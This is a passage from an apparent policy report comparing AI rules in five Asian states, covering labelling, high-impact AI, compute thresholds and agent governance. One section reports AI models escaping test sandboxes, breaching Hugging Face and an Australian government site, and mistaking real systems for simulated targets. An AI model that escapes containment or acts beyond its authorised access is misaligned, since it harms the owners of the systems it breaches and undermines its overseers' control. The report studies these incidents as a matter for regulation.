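This extra notice removes much of the benefit of an invisible label. For example, a small company whose app draws greeting cards with another company's image model could leave the cards unmarked and put the label in the metadata, but it would still have to display or speak a notice. For an app, one sentence on the screen before the download might be enough, so critics who told ETNews that the requirement makes invisible labels practically unusable are probably exaggerating in this case.

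A lawyer whom the newspaper did not name objected that the guideline contains a distinction missing from the Act. That is correct, but the November 2025 draft of the decree contained the same notice requirement. If the signed decree kept it, companies are legally required to give the notice. A company that reads the Act and the guideline but not the decree could easily miss this.

The lawyer would also put the duty of invisible marking on the model's developer. The Act places the labelling duty on AI businesses in general, but the developer is usually better placed to build a watermark into the output than a company that rents the model. The greeting card company can add metadata, which is easy to strip out, but it may have no way to change how the model generates images.

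### A lender that "provides" no AI

A second gap concerns a bank that builds its own software to screen loan applications. The Act's high-impact fields expressly include decisions such as loan screening, so the bank seems to be a typical case.

However, the duties fall only on developers and deployers of AI, and the bank could argue that it is neither. A developer has to provide its AI to others, and the bank would say that it keeps its software to itself and provides customers only with loans. A deployer uses a developer's AI, and here no outside developer exists. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described this reading at a seminar on 16 November, but called it out of touch with reality and asked for a clearer definition (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, ZDNet Korea).

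If the reading is right, the bank has no duty to warn applicants that AI will judge them, to check whether the system is high-impact, or to run a risk management plan. Even a bank that accepts that it is an AI business could claim the decree's exemption from notices and labels, which applies where a company uses AI only for internal business. Kang worries most about the missing warning, because applicants who don't know that software assessed them are unlikely to challenge the result.

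A reasonable objection to the bank's reading is that legislators named loans because wrong decisions hurt applicants, and the harm is the same whether the bank wrote the software or bought it. Under the bank's reading, the seller would have duties if the bank bought the software, but nobody would if the bank built its own. A court might well reject that result, but it would have to stretch the word "provide" to do so.

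Other laws narrow the gap. Since 2020, South Korea's credit information law has let borrowers ask whether a lender evaluated them automatically, demand an explanation and object to the result. But borrowers have to think to ask, whereas the AI Basic Act was meant to ensure that they were told without asking.

Lawyers advise companies not to rely on the gap. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, Lee Kwang-wook of the law firm Hwawoo (이, 2026) explained that a company does not become a deployer merely because its staff use generative AI to summarise internal documents. But Lee recommended a closer review wherever AI decides or strongly influences loans, insurance, hiring or medical care. The first step is to draw up an "AI map", an inventory of each system's supplier, purpose, data, effect on decisions and human checks.

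Corporate groups have the opposite problem with the word "provide". The Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which represents large companies, pointed out in October that a holding company and its subsidiaries are separate legal entities. A holding company that builds a chatbot and lets its subsidiaries' staff use it has therefore arguably "provided" AI to others. Read literally, the Act might cover a tool that summarises a group's meetings but not one used to refuse thousands of loans.

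One amendment could address both complaints. The FKI wants the Act to treat workplace AI separately from services for outside customers, but only where the AI is not high-impact. Kang wants the Act to cover in-house systems that affect the public. The amendment could exempt ordinary internal tools and state that anyone who uses AI for a high-impact decision has duties, whether or not they provide the AI to somebody else.

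### What different groups want from the ministry

The disagreement over high-impact AI begins with the "significant" effect that a system must be able to have, which the Act leaves undefined.

Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told ETNews that people can reasonably disagree about whether an AI system is high-impact. Since that test decides who has duties at all, Sun wants the criteria in a statute or a binding decree, not in a notice. A company can now follow the ministry's guideline on identifying high-impact AI and still find that a court reads the Act more strictly. Binding criteria would close that gap, but they would be slower to update, because even a decree has to go through the cabinet, while officials can revise a guideline in weeks.

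Kang is concerned that the Act's list of high-impact fields clearly includes loan screening but leaves it uncertain whether insurance pricing, automated investment and personnel decisions other than hiring are covered. Kang wants the Act to settle which of these uses are high-impact, not to classify them all that way. Human involvement doesn't make the answer simpler, because if an employee consults a score and then decides, somebody has to judge how much the score affected the decision. Vietnam's high-risk list leaves a similar question open for loans. Some South Korean companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that are probably not high-impact but could still harm consumers.

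The FKI sent the ministry 19 requests, most of which would narrow or divide the duties. It wants to limit "generative AI" to systems meant for making content such as text, pictures and video. The Act's definition refers to imitating the structure and characteristics of input data, which could cover software that only predicts a score. The FKI also wants a company that turns a general office tool into a high-impact service to bear the risk management duties, instead of the tool's original developer. The decree requires companies to publish their safeguards, but the FKI says much of that content is confidential technology and wants developers to be required to give it to deployers instead.

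Half of this last proposal is sensible. Developers currently only have to make an effort to give deployers information, so a deployer may be unable to explain a system that the law requires it to explain. But business customers and the public need different information, and a binding duty to inform deployers doesn't require hiding the name of the person in charge from everyone else. The decree already lets companies leave out trade secrets.

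The FKI also described a case from the drug industry. The ministry's guidance excludes AI used as a research and development tool from the high-impact duties, but companies cannot tell whether that covers software that searches for candidate drugs or predicts toxicity before clinical trials. They asked the ministry to list such uses as exempt and to set up a single point of contact for the views of the health ministry and the drug regulator. This is a fairly typical gap in guidance, and the ministry could close it with a few more examples.

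The National Assembly's researchers are more interested in what happens after an accident. Jung Joon-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service argued at the November seminar that the Act has too little on how developers and operators share liability and how victims obtain compensation. A model may work properly on delivery but develop a fault after further training or an update. Jung wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, and legislators to work out how existing damages rules and insurance would apply. But Jung advised against regulating just because a problem is expected, and called for an assessment of the economic and social effects before any new duty.

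The ministry has mostly agreed that the Act needs work. At the end of March, two months after the Act took effect, it set up a research group of about 50 people, with separate divisions for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September a smaller working group began turning the discussions into draft articles, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). The National Information Society Agency, which runs the process, is considering two versions of an article where opinions are sharply divided. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter, after consulting other agencies. In November the government said the aim was to support innovation by companies, which suggests that it is more sympathetic to the FKI's requests than to new liabilities.

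### The July amendments and the bills that followed

The amendments the Assembly passed in December 2025 took effect on 21 July 2026, together with the revised decree. They require public bodies to consider AI products and services first when buying, and provide support for groups that have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily (2026). They also create a procedure for confirming that a product qualifies as AI for public procurement. Lee warned companies not to confuse it with the older procedure for confirming whether a system is high-impact. A company that sells hiring software to a city government might need both.

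The July changes were mainly about promotion. They did not affect the labelling duty or the boundaries of high-impact AI, which were the subjects of most questions to the help desk.

Members of the Assembly took up some of those questions, introducing nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) on the news site iNews24. Legislators had agreed easily on the general articles in 2024, when the Act passed by 260 votes to one, but they are now arguing about the details.

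Two of the bills concern labels. *생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화* (박, 2026) describes the first, from Kim Woo-young of the governing Democratic Party. It would drop the label where AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. Exempting generated backgrounds is harder to justify than exempting colour correction, because a new background can place a real person somewhere they have never been. The bill would need a limit to avoid creating a new gap in labelling.

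The second bill, from Ahn Cheol-soo of the opposition People Power Party, would require developers to mark output in a machine-readable form and companies that build services on their models to add a label that people can recognise. This is close to what the unnamed lawyer wanted. The greeting card company would no longer need to worry about watermarks, but it could no longer choose an invisible label. In late September, a committee was still examining a bill along these lines.

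A third proposal, from Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party, would extend the high-impact fields to AI that strongly influences job assignments, task allocation and personnel management. The current list covers hiring but not what happens to employees afterwards. The bill would also protect people who provide labour without being employees, which could include delivery riders. The Act lets the government add fields by presidential decree, without waiting for the Assembly.

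Other bills would make public bodies review security before they use AI, affirm that developers may train on data that is not personal, and add children to the groups that the Act treats as vulnerable. Some deal with AI agents and the most capable models. On 13 October the cabinet approved a separate amendment about training data built with public money. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reports that the data would have to go to a shared platform called AI Hub, and ZDNet Korea adds that a single service would help developers find public and private data.

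Each disputed point is in a different layer of the rules, which decides who can fix it:

| Disputed point | Where the present text is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a bank "provides" its own AI | Act | Assembly |
| Whether scoring software is "generative" | Act | Assembly |
| What counts as a "significant" effect | Act, with factors in the decree | Assembly; the government can refine the factors |
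| AI that manages employees | Act's list of fields | Assembly or government |
| Publishing safeguards | Decree | Government |
| Extra notice for invisible labels | Guideline, probably also the decree | Ministry or government |
| Detailed safety and high-impact measures | Unfinished notices | Ministry |

The ministry can deal with the lower rows alone or through the cabinet, so delays there are hard to blame on the legislature. It cannot do this for the upper rows, which include the definitions. The drafters left the technical detail for later but had to write the definitions in 2024, and these are now the hardest part to change.

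### The legislative framework of 6 November

To make AI lawmaking more orderly, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation on 6 November, at a meeting led by its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo. According to the committee, legislators introduced 477 bills that mention AI in the 29 months up to 19 October, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, which is nearly five times as many per month.

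*AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (김, 2026) lists four principles. Ministries should build on the AI Basic Act, fill its gap in defence and national security, make regulation more predictable for companies, and respond quickly when AI causes harm. A ministry that wants a new AI rule should first try to amend an existing law or its decrees, and write a separate statute only if that fails. Defence and national security are exceptions because the Act does not apply to them. The committee also left open the possibility of a separate law on AI data centres, where speed may matter for industry.

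The most important point for companies is that the committee wants ministries to concentrate on clarifying existing standards rather than adding duties. It wants them to legislate quickly only when misuse of AI poses a real threat to life, safety or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it. Ha told the meeting that the aim was legislation that companies can predict and the public can feel safe with, according to ETNews.

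The framework is a guideline for the government's own law-making. *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다* (박, 2026) presents consistency between individual bills as a main reason for it. The committee will check whether ministries follow the framework, but it cannot stop members of the Assembly from introducing bills that ignore it. The framework also leaves open the question raised by the lending case. If a bank with its own loan software were said to have duties under the Act, Kang would see this as clarification and the bank would see it as a new duty.

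### Extending the grace period

On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' organisation, announced that it had asked the government to keep suspending penalties under the Act. This was one of 169 requests it sent to a presidential committee on regulation, the Office for Government Policy Coordination and the finance ministry. The federation argued that the transparency standards were unclear and that the notice on high-impact duties was not final. According to ETNews' *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"* (2026), smaller companies and start-ups, which can rarely afford legal departments, also complained that they were not ready. The government had not yet announced a decision.

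According to press reports, the grace period ends in January 2027. But the ministry promised "at least" one year, so it is unclear whether enforcement would resume then if the ministry said nothing. Most companies would first face the fine for failing to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, because that fine requires no prior order.

The federation's complaint about the notice is not very strong, because the notice will contain only recommendations and a company can write "this service uses generative AI" on a screen without it. The federation's argument about timing is better. The ministry intended to pursue changes to the Act by the end of December, three weeks before the first year is over, and the Assembly is unlikely to debate and pass them by then. Enforcement in January would therefore begin under provisions that the ministry plans to rewrite. In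 the federation's report, one AI developer described the risk that a company builds its systems to fit provisional standards and has to rebuild them when the standards change.

However, if provisional rules are a reason not to enforce the law, that reason may never go away. Officials left the detail to decrees, notices and guidelines so that they could keep revising them, which means a revision will nearly always be on the way.

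The ministry could begin enforcing the advance notice duty for products that plainly use generative AI, where the obligation is clear, and continue to suspend fines for high-impact AI until the definitions and the notice are settled. It could also resume investigations without fines, as it first proposed. Either course would give the working group evidence from real cases while it is still drafting.

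## How fast each system adapted to AI agents and frontier models

Governments leave detail to decrees and guidelines partly because they expect to update it faster than a legislature could. The dates of each instrument are a rough test of that expectation. AI agents and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are a harder test, because both changed quickly while officials were still drafting.

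### The intervals in days

The table shows the number of calendar days between official dates. If a rule is still missing, the count stops at the latest date on which it was known to be missing.

| Interval | State and instrument | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute passed to first detail | Vietnam, Decree 142 | 10 December 2025 to 30 April 2026 | 141 |
| | Japan, guideline | 28 May to 19 December 2025 | 205 |
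| | South Korea, decree | 26 December 2024 to 21 January 2026 | 391 |
| Law in force without the detail | South Korea, decree | Same day | 0 |
| | Vietnam, Decree 142 | 1 March to 1 May 2026 | 61 |
| | Vietnam, high-risk list | 1 March to 15 August 2026 | 167 |
| | Japan, guideline | 4 June to 19 December 2025 | 198 |
| | Vietnam, fines | From 1 March 2026, apparently still missing on 5 December | 279 |
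| | South Korea, safety notice | From 22 January 2026, still missing on 29 October | 280 |
| Draft to final rule | Japan, guideline | 5 to 19 December 2025 | 14 |
| | Vietnam, Decree 142 | 9 February to 30 April 2026 | 80 |
| | China, AI companions | 27 December 2025 to 10 April 2026 | 104 |
| | South Korea, decree | 8 September 2025 to 21 January 2026 | 135 |
| | Singapore, MAS guidelines | 13 November 2025 to 7 October 2026 | 328 |
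| First version to revision | Singapore, agent framework | 22 January to 20 May 2026 | 118 |
| | South Korea, decree | 22 January to 21 July 2026 | 180 |
| | Japan, Basic Plan | 23 December 2025 to 14 July 2026 | 203 |
| | South Korea, AI Basic Act | 21 January 2025 to 20 January 2026 | 364 |

Whether a text is binding does not reliably predict how quickly it is finished. Vietnam's decree binds companies, and by Digital Policy Alert's dates the government took 80 days from consultation to signature. The guidelines from MAS, Singapore's central bank, are not formally binding, but they took 328 days. Banks knew that MAS examiners would use the guidelines, so they had good reason to argue over the draft. Japan's text, which companies are free to ignore, took its headquarters 14 days.

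Officials revised lower-level rules sooner than legislators revised statutes, but the South Korean figures make the decree look quicker to adapt than it was. Officials revised it in July because the Assembly had amended the Act and delegated new matters. According to Shin & Kim, the main changes in the May draft included a wider list of groups with poor access to AI, such as job seekers, farmers and employees of small companies outside the capital region. None of these changes responded to new technology. Guidelines can also be slow to change. The ministry was still revising the one on high-impact AI in mid-September, eight months after the first version, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026).

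The counts also depend on the starting date. South Korea's ministry took 135 days from its first draft decree to the final one, but only 70 from the formal draft of November. The counts don't measure quality either. Companies in South Korea kept asking the help desk what the rules meant, even though the country's count was zero days, while Japan's 198 days, under a law without penalties, harmed nobody.

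Response times are more useful when measured from the date a technology reaches the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's regulators published draft measures on generative AI 132 days later and had binding measures in force after 258 days. Singapore published non-binding guidance on generative AI after 547 days. Singapore moved first on agents. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on 23 January 2025. Singapore published its agent framework 364 days later, and China's first national standard for connecting agents followed in June 2026, about 17 months after Operator's release. China's regulators probably moved quickly on chatbots because they could extend existing procedures. Those procedures are less suited to agents that book flights or move files.

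### Which rules cover agents

| State | Instrument that covers agents | Date | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | IMDA's agent framework | January 2026, revised in May | No |
| | MAS guidelines on AI risk | October 2026, applying from October 2027 | Not formally, but examiners use them |
| China | Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes, mainly on what a public agent writes |
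| | Connection standard and two industry pacts | June, July and November 2026 | No |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, if the agent is generative, high-impact or very large | January 2026 | Yes |
| | Ethics principles | August 2026 | No |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business; second Basic Plan | March and July 2026 | No |
| Vietnam | AI law and high-risk list | March and August 2026 | Yes, by risk tier |

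None of the instruments in this table that officials wrote specifically for agents is binding, though some of the general AI instruments are. Singapore's framework is the most detailed of those written for agents, and its revision after 118 days was substantive. According to Baker McKenzie, the additions include the risks of several agents working together, the use of agents from outside suppliers, and ways to manage changes so that a small modification does not cause larger failures.

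Vietnam comes closest to setting binding limits on what an agent may do, although its list doesn't use the word "agent". Many entries apply only where no person checks the system, so a bank that let an agent make high-value transfers alone would need a conformity assessment. No such list covers an agent that deletes a shop's customer records by mistake, however costly the error.

### Why a decree could not limit an agent's authority

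On 25 June 2026, Kim Hyun of South Korea's governing Democratic Party and 11 other members introduced a bill on AI agents. 안 reports that it would require businesses to set the scope of an agent's authority in advance and to manage the security and malfunction risks of connecting it to outside systems. Singapore's IMDA similarly advises restricting an agent's tools at the planning stage, but the bill would make such limits a legal duty.

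The ministry could not have added that duty to its enforcement decree, because a decree may regulate only what an Act has delegated. The AI Basic Act delegates the details of particular duties, which depend on what a system produces, how much computation was used to train it, or the field in which it is used. An ordinary office agent with access to a company's email and files may be subject only to the notice and labelling rules. If the ministry fined the agent's supplier for giving it too much access, the supplier could argue that nobody could have predicted such a duty from reading the Act.

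Companies with high-impact AI must already run a risk management plan and assign people to supervise the system, so the government could plausibly specify by decree that a plan for an agent must list what it may do without approval. The ministry could also recommend limits for all agents in a guideline at any time, but only the Assembly can make them compulsory for all.

Even then, legislators would have to decide how much approval to require. According to 김, Jung Joon-hwa, the parliamentary researcher who spoke at the November seminar, said that checking only after an agent has finished may be too late to prevent damage, but approving every step removes most of the benefit of using an agent. Jung wants rules that separate the actions a person must confirm beforehand from those an agent may complete alone.

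Companies already seem to require human approval for similar kinds of agent actions. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use agents. They generally kept final human approval for payments, changes to personal data, transfers of data outside the company and changes to access rights. Eight said the status and responsibility of each participant were legally uncertain, and seven were unsure how much of a user's authority they could hand to an agent. *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대* (2026), on the news site iNews24, reports that the privacy regulator plans to use these results in guidance on agents by the end of the year. Such guidance interprets a binding statute on personal data, so companies will probably take it more seriously than general principles, but it won't cover damage that an agent causes without using personal data.

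### A second statute for agents

The Korea Media Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and online services, is working on a broader answer. On 30 November 2026, researchers presented the outline of a law to protect users of AI services. iNews24's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026) describes four duties for agent services:

- keep the agent within the authority the user has delegated;
- get the user's confirmation before important actions;
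- keep a record of what the agent does on the user's behalf;
- let the user stop it immediately.

If an agent acted without confirmation and caused damage, the law would presume the business was at fault. This would help victims, because users can rarely prove what went wrong inside somebody else's software. The outline also proposes fines linked to turnover, whereas the AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won.

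The proposal again uses layered drafting. The statute would contain users' rights and minimum duties, while government-approved industry codes would settle technical matters such as how to verify a user's age. Kwon Eun-jeong, the law professor who leads the research group, argues that companies would have to comply but could choose the technical means.

The plan's weak point is speed. The commission has had a research group on the subject since 2024 but still has only an outline. Shin Hye-jin, a prosecutor at the event, expected ministries to need years to agree and said that legislation next year would be late. Industry representatives worried more about duplication. A lawyer for the chatbot company Wrtn proposed starting with self-regulation and legislating only where it fell short. The plan also has to fit the strategy committee's November framework, which favours amending existing laws.

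### How long it takes to reach 10^26 FLOP

Frontier models raise a different problem, because here South Korea's Act did delegate the crucial detail, the amount of training computation. The time needed to reach the decree's 10^26 FLOP is:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 calculations (FLOP) a second in the format used for training. At full speed, a cluster of 100,000 could therefore perform 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips are sometimes idle until data or results from other chips arrive. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which works out at about 35 per cent of full speed. At that rate, the 100,000 chips would need about 34 days.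 Newer chips are more than twice as fast, so a cluster of the same size could now do it in roughly two weeks.

A large developer can thus reach the threshold in a month, while one with 2,000 H100s would need more than four years. Public estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, show where some well-known models fall relative to the threshold. The Llama figure comes from Meta.

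| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | About 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so the strongest models of late 2026 have very probably passed 10^26 as well. Developers seldom publish this figure, so the ministry would have to rely on their own counts, especially while it is suspending most investigations.

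### Efficiency and reasoning at run time

ITIF called compute thresholds blunt when the ministry was still drafting the decree, and two trends have strengthened ITIF's criticism.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better algorithms halved the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has held, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when the South Korean law took effect in January 2026 will take only 10^25 by the spring of 2028. Many more developers could then offer capabilities that worried officials in 2026, using models well below the law's threshold.

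The second trend is reasoning at run time. Since 2024 developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and users can get better results by letting a model run longer or by running many copies. The threshold counts only training computation, so it excludes this use. Developers have also shifted effort from initial training to later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on practice tasks. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training computation than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

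The decree's second condition, that a model must apply the most advanced technology, solves half of this problem. It excludes models that pass 10^26 but are no longer at the frontier. It cannot bring in an efficient model that is dangerous at 3 × 10^25, because a model must meet all three conditions. As training becomes more efficient, more models like this will fall outside the article.

Training computation is still useful as a first filter. A developer knows it before release, can measure it without relying on a disputed test, and cannot easily hide a run that occupies 100,000 chips for a month. But it works best as a signal that a model needs closer review, and South Korea reviews only models that meet its computation threshold.

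It is also unclear which computation counts toward the threshold. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on the ministry's draft safety notice on 24 August 2026. It said the draft counts all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A developer may leave out computation that did not materially improve performance, but the draft doesn't define "materially". A developer with a final run of 9 × 10^25 operations and another 2 × 10^25 of earlier work could therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on how much of the earlier work counts.

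The draft also passes the full duty to anyone whose substantial modification brings a model within the article. Suppose a company rents a model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24 of its own, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26. If the other two conditions are met, the company must assess risks across the whole life of a model it did not build, while the original developer has no duty. The alliance reasonably wants to limit such a company's duty to the risks of its own changes. In 2025 the European Commission avoided most such cases by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

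### Europe's 10^25 and the bill on high-risk models

The threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times lower. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

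In South Korea, by contrast, a developer whose model is above the 10^26 computation threshold can argue that it fails one of the other two conditions, but the ministry has no power to include a model below the threshold. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) presents the three conditions as a way of considering computation, technical level and possible harm together, but the last two matter only for models above the threshold.

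On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of South Korea's opposition People Power Party and other members introduced a bill on high-risk AI models. It would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. According to 안, the sponsors argue that the current law has general rules on high-impact AI but no adequate system for dangerous models and cyberattacks.

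The Act lets the government set only a computation threshold by decree, so the government could have lowered the threshold to 10^25 but could not have given itself the power to select models by capability. Designating models by capability would cover efficient models that the threshold misses. However, developers can calculate how much computation they use, but they cannot know in advance whether an official will consider their model dangerous. Without published criteria and a way to object, the bill would make the rule less predictable.

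Of the other four states, Japan has gone furthest in singling out frontier models, though its safety institute can evaluate them only if developers cooperate. China's filing requirement covers public chatbots of any size, including frontier models.

### Responses to the agent incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during security tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had found an unknown flaw, left their isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had led some of its models to mistake real systems for simulated targets.

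South Korea's government cited both cases when it adopted its AI Ethics Principles on 21 August, a month after OpenAI's disclosure. *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), from the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, summarises the principles in detail. They replace ethics standards from 2020 and assign 126 tasks, 41 to suppliers of AI, 36 to its users, and 49 to government and society. They are based on Article 27 of the AI Basic Act and have no legal force, but other ethics standards and guidelines must build on them. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정* (정, 2026) reports that they emphasise that users, government and society share responsibility with developers. The government was surely preparing a document of that size before July, so the incidents explain some of its reasoning better than they explain why it was written.

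The ministry's safety notice changed more concretely. According to the law firm Baker Botts, an earlier draft required developers of the largest models to report a serious incident within seven days. The draft that the ministry published in July, and on which the Business Software Alliance commented in August, requires a first report within 24 hours, a report on the immediate response within seven more days, and a final report within 15 days of the first. The incidents probably do not explain the change, because officials had likely written most of the July draft before OpenAI's disclosure.

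The other four states are harder to connect to these events. Japan's cabinet adopted its second Basic Plan on 14 July, a week before OpenAI's disclosure. In the Cabinet Office's translation, the plan already describes agents that could find weaknesses, build an attack and revise it by themselves. Singapore had revised its framework in May, and Vietnam's incident-reporting deadlines had applied since 1 May.

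In September, OpenAI told the government of Australia, which is outside the five states, that one of its agents had broken into a government website. By mid-November, the government had responded by announcing legislation that would require independent evaluations and incident reports and create a new regulator, according to ZDNet Korea. It has not yet settled the criteria or the starting date, so companies will have no binding duty for some time.

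### Quick to loosen, slow to tighten

Layered drafting has helped governments adapt, but mostly by easing the rules for companies. South Korea's two extra conditions for large models, its suspension of enforcement and Vietnam's extra months for high-risk systems all lacked clear support in each country's statute. Officials could adopt these changes quickly because they favoured the companies with the most reason to sue.

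The limits of delegation matter when officials want to tighten a rule, because a company that must restrict its agents or submit a model for testing has a strong reason to challenge a duty with no basis in the statute. The proposals for compulsory limits on agents and for designating dangerous models therefore went to the Assembly. Japan has a more severe version of this problem because its Act delegates no power to impose duties on companies.

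China is the exception, as its regulators have repeatedly used ministry measures to add duties within months, most recently for AI companions. This lets China act faster, but companies that disagree with a measure have little chance of overturning it.

Fast rulemaking also costs companies money. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies that would have to comply, asked South Korea's ministry to postpone the safety notice until the research group on the Act had finished, because companies would otherwise build procedures for rules that might soon change. The alliance expects the group to reconsider even whether computation is the right test. But postponing the notice would prolong a timing gap that has existed since January. Some of the work would also survive a revision, since a company that can report an incident in 24 hours can also do so in seven days. The alliance's objection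 to vague definitions is stronger, because a company cannot build a reporting procedure without knowing what counts as an incident.

Guidance avoids most of these costs, since a company that disagrees with a new version can wait to adopt it. Singapore could revise its agent framework after four months because the framework isn't binding, which is also why it cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. Guidance is a sensible way to learn what good practice looks like, and Kim's survey suggests that companies working with agents are already converging on some of it. But it does little about suppliers that give an agent full access to a customer's systems because that is cheaper.

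The South Korean bill on agents could combine the two, depending on its wording. If the Assembly enacts a general duty to limit an agent's authority and delegates the methods to a decree, the ministry can update them as agents change. If the Act instead lists today's controls, the ministry will have to return to the Assembly for every new kind of agent. A duty without a stated purpose or scope would invite the constitutional objection to blanket delegation, so the drafters will need to specify at least which risks the limits are meant to prevent.

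## What a foreign AI developer must do in the five states

A foreign developer has to deal with all five systems at once, including the parts officials have not finished. A hypothetical US company has $4 billion in annual revenue and has trained its newest model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. From California it runs a public chatbot, an agent that works in a customer's email, files and browser, and an API that lets other companies build the model into their own software. Two million people in South Korea use the chatbot on an average day. The company wants to sell all three products in all five states.

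| State | What the law requires | What officials only advise | What the company cannot yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Appoint a representative, notify users, label output, manage the model's risks and report on them | The detailed measures in the five guidelines | How to report, and when fines will begin |
| Vietnam | Classify the chatbot and agent, notify the ministry, mark AI-made media, report serious incidents | Very little, because officials may not explain statutes through guidance | The fines, and how far the local presence rule reaches |
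| China | File before opening a public service, or stay out | Standards and pacts on agents | How the police will use Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law |
| Japan | Cooperate with government measures | The headquarters' guideline and the longer business guidelines | Whether the review of the Act will add duties |
| Singapore | Obey general laws, chiefly on personal data | The agent framework and voluntary testing | What tests banks will demand under the central bank's guidelines |

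### How far the laws reach

Most of these rules can apply to a company that has no office in the country. South Korea's Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users. *국내대리인 역할은 무엇? (이, 2026)*, a column by Lee Su-kyung of the law firm Hwawoo, gives the example of a company that offers a Korean-language interface but has no server or office in the country. Vietnam's AI law covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. Singapore's data protection statute applies to organisations with or without an office there and requires them to name a data protection officer.

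China's generative AI measures cover any service offered to the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked. Japan's guideline also addresses overseas companies but is not binding.

Rules for foreign developers are hard to enforce because a government can't easily question staff abroad or collect a fine from a company with no local bank account. South Korea and Vietnam therefore require some foreign companies to have someone in the country who answers to officials.

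### South Korea's domestic representative

Article 36 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires an AI business with no address or business office in the country to appoint a representative if it meets any one of four tests in the Act's enforcement decree.

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$662 million) in the previous year.
- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won (about US$6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year.
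- It had an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- The ministry has fined it for disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach.

The invented company meets the first three. In Lee's summary, only the user test is limited to South Korea, so a company with large sales elsewhere and a few hundred South Korean customers may also need a representative. Companies convert revenue into won at the previous year's average exchange rate, so a weaker won could push a company over the revenue threshold without any growth.

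The representative submits the results of safety work on large models and asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact. It also supports the measures required for high-impact AI, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and current. The representative must have an address or office in South Korea but need not be South Korean, although the help desk expects it to communicate well in Korean. The company reports the representative's name and contact details to the ministry and publishes them on its website. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the law treats the breach as the company's own.

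The Act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won for failing to appoint a representative, which is the figure Cooley, an American law firm, gives. But according to Lee's column, the decree fixes the fine at 20 million won (about US$13,000), whether it is the company's first breach or its third. That is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the first test. The grace period suspends the fine until at least January 2027.

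### One filing in seven months

By 7 August 2026, Anthropic was the only foreign company that had both appointed a representative and reported it to the ministry, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies by the end of the year to hear why they were late.

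Part of the delay may come from the wording of Article 36. Google and OpenAI have South Korean subsidiaries, and a company could argue that such a subsidiary counts as a business office in the country. A ministry official told the site that the requirement depends on who runs the service. If the invented company opened a sales subsidiary in Seoul but kept running the chatbot from California, it would still need a representative. The ministry's reading is sensible, because a parent and its subsidiary are separate legal persons, but no court has tested it.

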